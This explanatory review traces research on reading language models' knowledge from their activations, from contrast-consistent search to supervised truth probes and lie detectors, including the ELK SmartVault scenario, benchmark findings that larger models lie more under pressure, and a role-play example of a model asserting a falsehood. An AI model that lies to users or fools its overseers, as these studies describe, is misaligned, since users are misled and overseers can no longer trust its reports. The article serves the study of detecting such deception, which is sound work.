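# From unsupervised search for latent knowledge to supervised truth probes and lie detection, 2023–2025

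## What does it mean to read a language model's knowledge from its activations?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. As it does so, it computes long lists of numbers that its users never see. Since 2022, researchers have tried to work out from those numbers what a model takes to be true, regardless of what it writes. The best-known early method, contrast-consistent search, used no labelled examples. Most later methods learn from examples that people have labelled as true or false, or as honest or deceptive.

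Researchers examine a model's activations because its text may not match the information it holds. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, argue that training can cause this mismatch. A model trained to imitate human writing may learn to repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Because the problem lies in what training rewards, they doubt that larger models alone will solve it. "Latent knowledge" usually means information that a model represents internally, whether or not its output states it. The word "knowledge" need not imply a mind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, use it as shorthand for information about the real world that the network encodes.

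### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, so the last token's vector in a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. These vectors are the model's activations, also called hidden states.

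A model produces one such vector for every token at every layer, so a researcher has to choose which to use. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last token in the last layer, though the middle layers sometimes worked better. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study of deception, used layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B and averaged over all but the last five tokens of each response.

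A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers because they take readings at many places in a network without changing it. In ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers they studied, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99 percent of the test photographs, and the error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31 percent after the last block of layers.

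Deeper layers produce that result by rearranging the information about the image so that a very simple classifier can use it. They cannot add information, because each layer computes its output from the layer before. A probe measures how accessible the information is to such a classifier. The same paper also reports that, in a network for recognising handwritten digits, probes on layers with random, untrained weights reduced the error from 8 to 2 percent. A probe can therefore succeed on a property that the network never learned, and its success does not show that the network uses the property.

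Probes on language models work in the same way and can target almost anything; *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding vulnerabilities in software, gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example. Most of these probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector $\phi$ by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

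$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights and $p$ is the probability that the property is present. When labels exist, logistic regression finds the weights by minimising the average of $-\log q$ over the training examples, where $q$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

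Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and that training had arrived at the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −1.

| Statement | Activation | Weighted sum plus constant | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (2.0, 1.0) | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Cats are mammals | (1.5, −0.5) | 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Paris is in Japan | (0.5, 1.0) | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 0.27 |
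| Cats are reptiles | (0.0, 0.5) | 0 − 0.5 − 1 = −1.5 | 0.18 |

On a graph, the probe is a straight line with the true statements on one side and the false ones on the other. The weights (2, −1) form a vector at right angles to that line, which is what papers mean by a "direction" for truth. The average loss is 0.18, compared with 0.69 for a probe that always answers 0.5. Doubling the weights and the constant would lower the loss further without moving the line, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, as Natarajan and colleagues do.

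The two true statements in the table are also the two more familiar ones. A probe that measured familiarity rather than truth would have produced the same numbers, so we can't tell from these four points which one the probe measures.

The labelled version works fairly well with real models. Burns and colleagues trained logistic regression on ten datasets of two-answer questions, and it answered 83.7 percent correctly, averaged over five models. The models' own answers were right 67.2 percent of the time, after a correction for their bias towards one option. Some of that gap may come from the probe learning the particular task from its labels, so the gap is not a precise measure of knowledge missing from the models' answers.

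Any probe needs access to the model's internals, called white-box access. Black-box methods use only the text, for instance by having a second language model check the first one's output for signs of deception. Natarajan and colleagues give the usual argument for white-box methods, which is that a capable model may learn to produce innocuous text, including its written reasoning.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

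*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem, known as ELK, that much of this research aims to solve. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe, published the report a year before the paper by Burns and colleagues.

Their running example is an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A neural network, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions, and the system carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks good. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, because otherwise it could not forecast the video. ELK is the problem of getting that information out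 of the predictor.

An obvious approach is to attach a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, to the predictor's internal computation. People train the reporter on questions they can answer confidently and hope that it also answers the hard ones honestly. But two different kinds of reporter give the same answers in training, as long as the labels are correct. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms, so after a theft it reports that the diamond is gone. The "human simulator" instead reports that the diamond is safe, because that is what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and those are the only cases where people need the reporter. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistakes.

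Better training data only partly helps. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, plan a trick that would fool other people, and then label what really happened. These labels would expose a reporter that imitates the fooled observers, but not one that imitates the best reasoning open to any human. That second reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

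These worst-case arguments show that a training method could produce the wrong reporter, but not how often it would do so in practice. Christiano and colleagues also make a point that applies directly to probes. If a single neuron represented the diamond's presence, they write, researchers could simply read it, after ruling out that it represented "a human thinks there is a diamond". If the concept were instead a complicated function of the whole network, a reporter could more or less invent the structure researchers were looking for. A linear probe can work only if the representation of truth is near the simple end of that range.

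### Why labels are hard to get

When people label "Cats are mammals" as true, the label records what they know. Farquhar and colleagues point out that nobody has labels for what the model itself knows, since people can only write down their own beliefs. If a model has learned the wrong date for an obscure battle, a historian's label for that date will be correct but won't match what the model has learned. A readout of the model's knowledge would be most useful for questions that nobody can label, such as whether an intricate program contains a flaw that every reviewer has missed.

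Researchers usually get around the first difficulty by inferring belief from behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when it is under no pressure to lie, provided that the answer fits its responses to related questions. The benchmark asks each question three times in neutral terms, adds two indirect yes-or-no questions, and records "no belief" if the answers conflict. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) uses the term "default belief" for the stance that the ordinary assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The study samples five answers per question and discards the questions on which the assistant disagrees with established fact.

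This filter is sensible, but on the questions that pass it, the facts, human opinion and the model's usual answer all coincide, so we can't use them to tell whether a probe has found the model's belief or only what people would say. The procedure also assumes that a belief measured in one setting persists in another. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They suspect that the instruction had changed Gemini's belief, in which case Gemini was not lying about its identity.

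Errors in the labels matter too. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if an honest reporter took 10,000 examples to learn, training would need a label error rate well below one in 10,000, which is hard for human labellers to achieve. Burns and colleagues went further and concluded that researchers should try to do without labels, and they developed contrast-consistent search to attempt this.

### Truth, belief, lies and strategic deception

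Research on probes often conflates a statement being false, the model believing it to be false, the model lying, and the model deceiving someone for a purpose. A detector built for one of these can fail to detect the others.

Whether a statement is true depends on the world, while a model's belief, in the working sense above, is what it answers when nothing pushes it to answer otherwise. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). The distinction matters in practice because a test that only counts correct answers would have favoured the larger models, which lied more.

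*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. A lie can therefore turn out to be true, as in Sartre's story "The Wall", where a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. Research on lie detectors often drops the requirement of intent and counts any statement that contradicts the model's belief as a lie. Ren and colleagues keep the requirement in their definition, but they build the intent into their scenarios and don't check for it in each response.

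Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. It doesn't require lying. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She truthfully replies that he has been ill for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before. A detector that looks for statements the speaker believes are false would not flag her answer. Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions and running the detector on the replies.

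One exchange from the experiments of von Klinski and colleagues shows how the four differ. They instructed a model to be "a staunch conspiracy theorist" and asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. The model answered that the government had obviously faked it in Hollywood. This is false, and it contradicts the model's default belief, since the same model said the landing was real when given ordinary instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues count the answer as a lie because it contradicts that belief, arguing that users meet the same false content whatever produced it. Under the traditional definition, it is a lie only if the model intends the user to believe it, which is doubtful when the model has been told to play a part. Smith and colleagues compare such cases to an actor speaking lines. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the model is pursuing an outcome, as it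 would be in strategic deception. A truth probe should therefore flag the answer, even though a detector of strategic deception should not.

### Testing a detector

The Moon-landing answer is on-policy data, which means the tested model generated it. Off-policy data is text that someone else wrote and fed to the model as though it were the model's own. Natarajan and colleagues train their probes off-policy. They enter the same factual sentence as the model's response twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and train a logistic regression to distinguish the two cases. They test the probes on responses the model wrote itself. Off-policy examples are easy to produce and control, but they don't show whether the model would ever make such a statement unprompted. Von Klinski and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study of role-play.

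Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC. The curve plots the share of lies caught against the share of honest responses wrongly flagged as the threshold for flagging a response varies. The area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest response, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

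Take three lies with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest responses with scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes twelve pairs of one lie and one honest response. The lie at 0.9 outscores all four honest responses, and the lies at 0.7 and 0.4 outscore three each. The detector ranks ten of the twelve pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

The figure does not depend on an alarm threshold or on how common lies are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but can make a detector look better than it would be in real use. With a threshold of 0.65, the detector in the example catches two of the three lies and flags one of the four honest responses. If a deployed model lied once for every thousand honest responses, the same rates would produce about 250 false alarms for each lie told.

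Scores can also fall below 0.5. Natarajan and colleagues measured 0.374 when they tested a standard deception probe on scenarios from Ren and colleagues' benchmark that pressure a model to contradict facts it knows. The probe scored the deceptive response higher than the honest one in only about 37% of pairs. Reversing its verdicts would raise the figure to 0.626, but knowing to reverse them would require labels from those same scenarios.

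## How did contrast-consistent search work, and why did it attract researchers?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses a rule of logic instead of labels. "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a clear-cut question, so a probe that detects truth should give one of them a high probability and the other a low one. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model would satisfy this rule, and they searched the activations for a direction that did. They released the paper in December 2022 and presented it as a poster at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2023.

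### From a question to a pair of activations

The researcher first writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". These two texts, $x^+$ and $x^-$, form a contrast pair. Other tasks use different labels. For the film review "I loved this movie", both texts ask whether the sentiment is positive or negative, and one ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". The researcher doesn't need to know the right answer to write a pair. The language model then processes both texts, and the researcher records an activation vector for each, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

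One of the two texts is true and the other is false, but they also end in different words, and that difference is much easier to detect. Suppose each activation consisted of only two numbers, the first depending on the last word and the second on whether the answer is correct.

| Text | Activation | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (6, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |
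| Are cats reptiles? Yes | (6, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats reptiles? No | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |

A probe that read the first number could give every "Yes" text a high probability and every "No" text a low one. It would obey the rule perfectly while answering "Yes" to every question. To prevent this, CCS normalises the two halves separately. It computes the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts, $\mu^+$, and of all the "No" texts, $\mu^-$, and subtracts each from its own half:

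$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

In the example, the means are (6, 0) and (2, 0). Subtracting them makes the first number always zero, leaving only the difference in truth. Real activations don't separate the last word's effect from truth so cleanly. If that effect varies from question to question, subtracting an average will not remove all of it.

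### The loss

CCS applies one linear probe, of the kind described earlier, to both halves of every pair. A labelled probe would adjust its weights to match the labels. CCS adjusts them to minimise a quantity that depends only on the probe's own outputs:

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term, the confidence loss, is small when at least one probability is close to 0. CCS averages the sum of the two losses over all contrast pairs.

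To answer a question, the trained probe combines its two readings, because $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ both estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes" and may differ slightly:

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\big]$$

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Prediction for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
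| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Both terms are necessary because a probe could minimise the consistency loss alone by answering 0.5 to everything, and the confidence loss alone by answering 0 to everything. The combined loss penalises both of these useless solutions more than a probe that commits to one answer.

Burns and colleagues ran the search ten times on each dataset, starting from random weights, and kept the run with the lowest loss, which they could identify without labels. Schouten and Bloem (2025) still described the behaviour of this two-part loss as only partially understood, and recast the search as an eigenproblem, which has an exact solution.

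### Which side means "true"?

A probe that outputs 0.9 for the "Yes" text and 0.2 for the "No" text has the same loss as one that outputs 0.2 and 0.9, yet the two give opposite answers. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but its loss does not determine which group has the answer "Yes". Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the groups on each test set and reported the higher accuracy.

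Using the test labels to decide whether to reverse a probe's answers favours CCS. For example, a probe that answers 70, 60, 40 and 30 percent of the questions correctly on four datasets averages 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. If a researcher may reverse its answers wherever that helps, the scores become 70, 60, 60 and 70, and the average rises to 65. No probe can score below 50 percent on a test set under this rule. The methods that Burns and colleagues compared with CCS did not get this adjustment.

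The advantage hardly matters for a probe that is right 90 percent of the time, since a handful of labelled questions would be enough to tell which side means "true". It matters more when accuracy is close to chance, as it was for several of the models in the paper. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, reviewed the paper about a year later and relied on fairer comparisons that his colleagues had tried. He concluded that these lowered the headline figures significantly but that the results generally held up.

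Burns and colleagues also sketched a way to orient the probe without labels. If "cats are mammals" and "cats are reptiles" fall into different groups, one of them is false, so the combined statement "cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" is false too. The group that contains the combined statement is therefore the false one. They did not test the idea, which requires a model that handles "and" reliably. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used it to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

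Burns and colleagues also used labels to balance every dataset so that each answer was correct about half the time. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* identifies this as a hidden dependence on labels and reports that the method performs worse without the balancing. The normalisation step may explain why. If the answer to both questions about cats had been "Yes", both "Yes" texts would have had the activation (6, 1), and subtracting their mean would have left (0, 0), removing the information about truth along with the effect of the wording.

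A less extreme imbalance removes only some of the information. If "Yes" is correct for 90 percent of the questions, the second number averages 0.8 over the "Yes" texts and −0.8 over the "No" texts. Normalisation subtracts these averages, so when the correct answer is "Yes", the two halves move from 1 and −1 to 0.2 and −0.2. A probe then needs much larger weights to separate them confidently. A researcher with a set of unanswered questions would not usually know the balance in advance.

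### What the experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, which covered sentiment, news topics, logical entailment, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), used 60 percent for the search and 40 percent for testing, and phrased each dataset's questions in about nine ways. They compared CCS with "zero-shot" answers, which are the answers the model gives the higher probability when it is given no examples. Calibrated zero-shot answers are corrected so that the model chooses each option half the time. The datasets were balanced, which helps this correction as well as CCS.

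| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Labelled logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

These figures are percentages of correct answers. The 4-point improvement is an average over five models, although the abstract gives the number as six. Burns and colleagues left out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, which inflated its zero-shot score.

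Logistic regression trained on labels served as the ceiling. CCS closed 4.0 of the 16.5 points between the calibrated answers and that ceiling, or 24 percent of the gap. Measured from the uncalibrated answers, which were right 62.8 percent of the time, it closed 8.4 of 20.9 points, or 40 percent. The 24 percent figure is the better one because anyone could calibrate the answers without labels for individual questions. Choosing the orientation by test accuracy makes both percentages somewhat too high.

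The average gain also depends heavily on one model. T5 improved by 12.7 points, while the other four models changed by between −2.2 and +5.7. Without T5, the mean gain over calibrated answers is a little under 2 points. Burns and colleagues calculated that sampling the test questions added an error of at most about 0.8 points, so the 4-point difference is unlikely to be due to which questions were sampled, though it could still depend on which models were chosen.

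The accuracy of CCS varied less with the phrasing of the questions than the accuracy of calibrated answers did, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1. But EleutherAI, a research group that later tried to improve the method, described its effectiveness as highly variable across runs, datasets and models.

Burns and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether CCS had found something general about truth, so they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the others. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They took this as evidence that models may represent truth in a similar way across tasks. The result is less decisive than it looks, because they scored each test set using whichever orientation of the probe was more accurate, so a direction whose meaning reversed on a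 new task would still have counted as a success.

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues tested CCS where the model's output at the last word should have carried little information about whether a label was right. They used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, gave it reviews with no words missing, and put the label in the middle of the text instead of at the end. CCS reached 93.7 percent accuracy on the Amazon reviews, while a method based on that output reached 71.6 percent. This is good evidence that activations can hold more usable information than a particular output, though it comes from one model on one easy task.

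Such a direction was also easy to find. CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, although results varied widely between datasets. A simpler method, which took the direction of greatest variation among the differences between paired activations, averaged 70.1 percent accuracy, an early sign that the contrast pairs accounted for most of CCS's performance.

### The misleading prefix

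Alignment researchers were most interested in applying the method to a model that gives wrong answers while representing the right ones internally. Burns and colleagues tried to create such a case by placing absurd questions and answers before each test question. One stated that human life expectancy in the United States is 10 years, and another that telescopes work by emitting beams from the eye. A model that imitates its context might then answer the test question wrongly too, even if it represented the right answer.

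With UnifiedQA, the test appeared to succeed. Calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This result understandably drew attention, because a probe that used no labels still recovered the better answers when the model's own answers had become worse.

The details of the prefix experiment make it weaker evidence about falsehood. The prefix barely affected the other five models, whose accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points and in two cases rose. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and they acknowledged in a footnote that the prefix may have lowered accuracy only because it was unlike the text the model usually handled. Many of the words UnifiedQA was most likely to write about film reviews after the absurd prefix were irrelevant, including numbers like those in the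 prefix. They considered this some evidence of imitation, but it could equally mean that the prefix had confused the model about what kind of answer to give, rather than led it to state something it represents as false.

The success also depended on which activations CCS used. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. The figures above come from the encoder. In the decoder, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, roughly as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers.

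None of these experiments involved a model trying to deceive anyone. Burns and colleagues wrote that they knew of no way to test for that, and suggested lie detection as a future stress test. They also noted that CCS requires the model to be able to judge whether a statement is true and to actually do so as it processes the text. Otherwise, the activations contain no such judgment for a probe to find.

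### The argument for doing without labels

Much of the appeal of contrast-consistent search came from Burns's argument that methods without labels might still work once models surpass human knowledge. Its 4-point gain over calibrated answers would not have attracted many people by itself.

Burns imagined a model trained to predict news articles from their publication dates. If it became good enough to predict articles about future events, it would hold information that nobody could label. He argued that, for an unsupervised method, there need be no fundamental difference between questions people can answer and questions they cannot. Success with current models would therefore be some evidence about how the method would work on more capable ones.

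The argument depends on future models representing truth in a way that a simple search can find. Burns thought this likely. A model that predicts text benefits from tracking whether the text so far is accurate, because accurate passages tend to continue accurately. Models seem to track sentiment for a similar reason, and often represent it as a direction in activation space.

He acknowledged two obstacles. A model might contain a great deal of knowledge that it doesn't connect to sentences, just as a game-playing program can have superhuman concepts that it never links to language. A model trained on human text would also probably represent what a person would say, and that feature obeys the rule of negation too, because a person who believes that cats are mammals also rejects the claim that they are not. This is the "human simulator" from the ELK report, and the CCS loss does not exclude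 it.

As a remedy, Burns proposed searching for every feature that behaves like truth, expecting to find only a few, and then using very hard questions to tell them apart. On such questions, the feature for human opinion should be near 50 percent because people don't know the answer, while the feature for the model's own belief should be closer to 0 or 100 percent. One reader objected that people are sometimes confident and wrong. The objection is serious because the SmartVault is such a case. The remedy would work for questions that people know they can't answer, but not when they have been fooled.

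Paul Christiano, a co-author of the ELK report, welcomed the research but thought the central question was how simply a model represents truth, not whether the method used labels. In his view, unsupervised methods mostly work when the model represents truth simply enough, and supervised methods that favour simple probes need almost the same assumption. If truth is a single direction, reporting it is much simpler than most ways of cheating, such as working out what a human judge would believe, so a probe trained with labels would probably find it too. Leaving out the labels does not make a complicated representation easier to find.

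Christiano saw the main value of unsupervised methods in checking results, because a probe that succeeds without labels cannot merely have been fitted to them. But he expected a method to work better if researchers also used whatever labels they had. Burns accepted the clarification and described a broader aim of combining enough properties of truth, including simplicity, that only one feature could satisfy them all. He estimated a 75 to 80 percent chance that future models would represent truth in a convenient form, or that researchers could easily modify them to do so. Christiano put the chance at better than even for models somewhat beyond human level.

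They differed more on how to interpret the experiments. Christiano found it unsurprising that a probe could match a model's own answers, since a model about to give an answer probably represents something close to it. Burns had expected that finding such a feature would require labels. On Christiano's view, only improvement beyond the model's own answers would count as evidence of hidden knowledge. Christiano estimated that CCS had covered about half of the gap to logistic regression, which is higher than either the 24 or the 40 percent figure.

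Christiano's point seems right about the CCS paper. Its experiments used questions that people can answer, so they could not show that an unsupervised search finds the model's belief when a supervised one would not. Burns himself said that the paper did not show this. He kept working on the wider idea and later co-authored *Unsupervised Elicitation* with Wen, Ankner and others. That paper presents a method for training models without human labels that was competitive with training on human labels.

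### The reception

Researchers began planning extensions within weeks. Four participants in a training programme for alignment researchers, including Hänni and Laurito, proposed adding further rules of logic to the search in *Possible ways to expand on Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models*. For any two statements P and Q, for instance, the probabilities of "P and Q", "P and not Q", "not P and Q" and "neither" should add up to 1, which might make the confidence loss unnecessary. They also hoped to find other concepts, such as the momentum of a simulated particle, by writing down the rules that those concepts obey. Their most optimistic hope was to find an AI system's goals in this way.

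One reader replied to their plans that the first thing to check was whether the method measured truth or only something that correlated with it in these datasets. Another suggested that a probe might respond to how likely a phrase was as a continuation, since correct answers are often more likely. In the same discussion, Burns called CCS more of a prototype than a method ready for practical use.

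Researchers were nevertheless more enthusiastic about CCS than the evidence justified. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger considered the research direction interesting and promising but thought that people had often been carried away by a rough impression of the results. After Farquhar and colleagues published their critique of the method at the end of 2023, a curator of an online forum for alignment research highlighted it. He wrote that people had frequently described CCS to him as one of the biggest recent advances in aligning existing kinds of AI, and that he knew of dozens who had wanted to start research in this direction. This is only one well-placed person's impression, but it is consistent with the number of follow-up projects.

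In a review from about the same time, Chan recalled that OpenAI's alignment team had been very excited about the work and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, had called it "Very Dignified Work!" Chan had expected the experiments to fail, and he credited Burns for trying a simple idea when others doubted it could work. In hindsight, he thought the results were somewhat overstated and CCS in its original form was not especially promising, but he still thought the problem deserved more experiments.

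In the comments under the review, one researcher argued that many people had dramatically overrated the results, misunderstood what Burns and colleagues did and why it worked, and expected the method to succeed in cases where it fails. Another commenter suggested that the paper benefited from appearing when ELK was new and exciting, and when Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, were investing heavily in studying models' internals. This commenter added that the paper expressed truth as a short formula, which made people want CCS to succeed. A third thought that the community had overrated other popular papers just as much. The first replied that the misconceptions about CCS had lasted longer, probably because the concepts behind it had held up better than the method.

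## What did the first re-analyses find in 2023?

In the first half of 2023, researchers outside the original team repeated parts of the CCS experiments and ran checks that the paper had left out. They mostly wanted to know how much of the accuracy came from CCS itself and whether the feature it found represented truth.

### Random probes

Fabien Roger published the first re-analysis in March 2023. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* covers two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a labelled linear probe was at least 90 percent accurate. On other datasets, CCS might fail simply because the activations held too little linear information about the answers. The restriction also means his results describe the favourable cases. He ran everything with ten random seeds and modified the released code, which he said contained major bugs.

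Roger first measured the accuracy of untrained probes, which Burns and colleagues had not done. Each probe was a random direction of the kind from which CCS starts its search. These probes averaged 75 percent accuracy on some of the easier datasets. The scoring rule described earlier helps them, because it lets a researcher reverse a probe's answers whenever that raises its accuracy. But flipping a coin for 400 questions would score only about 52 percent under that rule, so the random probes must have picked up real information. The activations on these datasets apparently differ so much between right and wrong answers that even an arbitrary direction captures part of the difference.

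Roger concluded that researchers should compare CCS with random probes, because 50 percent is too low a baseline. Burns agreed in a reply under the post, but pointed out that going from 75 to 95 percent still removes four-fifths of the errors. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Roger's test can't settle this because it left out the harder datasets and four of the six models.

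### One direction or many?

Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so that a little extra information would be enough to identify the model's own belief. Roger tested this with a procedure that Nora Belrose had suggested, which runs CCS repeatedly and requires each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. With UnifiedQA and all the datasets combined, accuracy fell from 92 to 91 percent on the second run and declined only slightly over twenty runs. Mixtures of these directions often worked as well. Just choosing which of the twenty to include in a mixture takes 20 yes-or-no choices, more than the "small number" of bits Burns had in mind.

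Burns replied that twenty directions need not be twenty different features. Suppose every true statement had the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1). Three probes could each read a different one of the three numbers. Their directions would be at right angles, yet they would always give the same answers. Roger used a similar example in the discussion. The directions represent different features only if their probes disagree about some statement, and Roger reported the probes' accuracy but not how often they agreed. Two probes that are each right 91 percent of the time can disagree on up to 18 percent of the questions, so they could still differ meaningfully, especially on questions that people commonly get wrong.

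In another experiment, Roger subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, then removed the resulting direction from every activation. The accuracy of both CCS and the labelled probe fell to about 50 percent. Roger inferred that this one direction contained all the information about truth that a linear probe could use, and that CCS had not found it. Burns was more hopeful and took the result as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. Neither reading is safe, because a commenter saw the same drop after removing the difference in means from artificial data with two separate informative dimensions. The experiment therefore does not show that a model stores truth in a single direction.

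### Right answers from a probe that breaks the rule

The case for CCS was that truth obeys the rule of negation and few other features do. A probe that has found truth should therefore have a low loss on new questions too. For comparison, Roger used a useless probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. Its loss is

$$(0.4 + 0.4 - 1)^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2,$$

the lowest that any constant output can reach. On questions held back from the search, the trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than this.

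Probes that broke the consistency rule could still answer correctly. If a probe gives 0.99 to the "Yes" text and 0.90 to the "No" text, it rates two contradictory answers as very likely true, and its loss is about 1.6. But the combined prediction is 0.545, which counts as "Yes". Roger found that the probes often rated both answers true or both false, but were usually more confident about the right one. A chart early in the original paper shows confident and consistent probabilities, but it used the same questions as the search. Burns acknowledged that the caption should have mentioned this. He thought the distinction mattered little, since a method without labels can always include the questions of interest in its search. His argument defends the accuracy figures, but if a probe breaks the rule on new questions and still answers them correctly, the rule does not explain why it got them right.

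With GPT-J, CCS was also sensitive to text added after the answer. When Roger added "That's right!" or a request for a mark, the accuracy of CCS on the last layer sometimes dropped sharply. Logistic regression, which is trained with labels, was unaffected, so the activations still contained the information that CCS missed. CCS was more robust when it used activations from eight layers earlier. The problem did not appear with UnifiedQA.

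Roger thought the results did not support the claim that CCS had found a unique truth direction or could classify any text as true or false. He did think it had found a property that the datasets share. A single probe trained on all of them did about as well as separate probes, and on datasets where CCS was accurate, searches from different starting points arrived at similar directions. It remained unknown whether that property was the model's belief. He still considered the approach promising, because methods that don't use labels might be less likely to recover only what a human would say.

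### Do the contrast pairs do most of the work?

In May 2023, Scott Emmons argued that most people wrongly credited CCS's performance to its loss instead of its contrast pairs. The method builds the pairs first and then minimises the loss, but other researchers had almost never mentioned the pairs in conversations with him. His evidence came from the original paper, which compares CCS with principal component analysis, a much older technique.

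Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the difference within each pair, the normalised "Yes" activation minus the normalised "No" activation. In the earlier example with two-number activations, the difference for "Are cats mammals?" is (0, 1) − (0, −1) = (0, 2), and for "Are cats reptiles?" it is (0, −2). All the variation is in the second number, which depends on truth. A probe can then answer "Yes" or "No" from the sign of that number, without the CCS loss.

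| Model | CCS | Principal component |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 65.7 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 60.8 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
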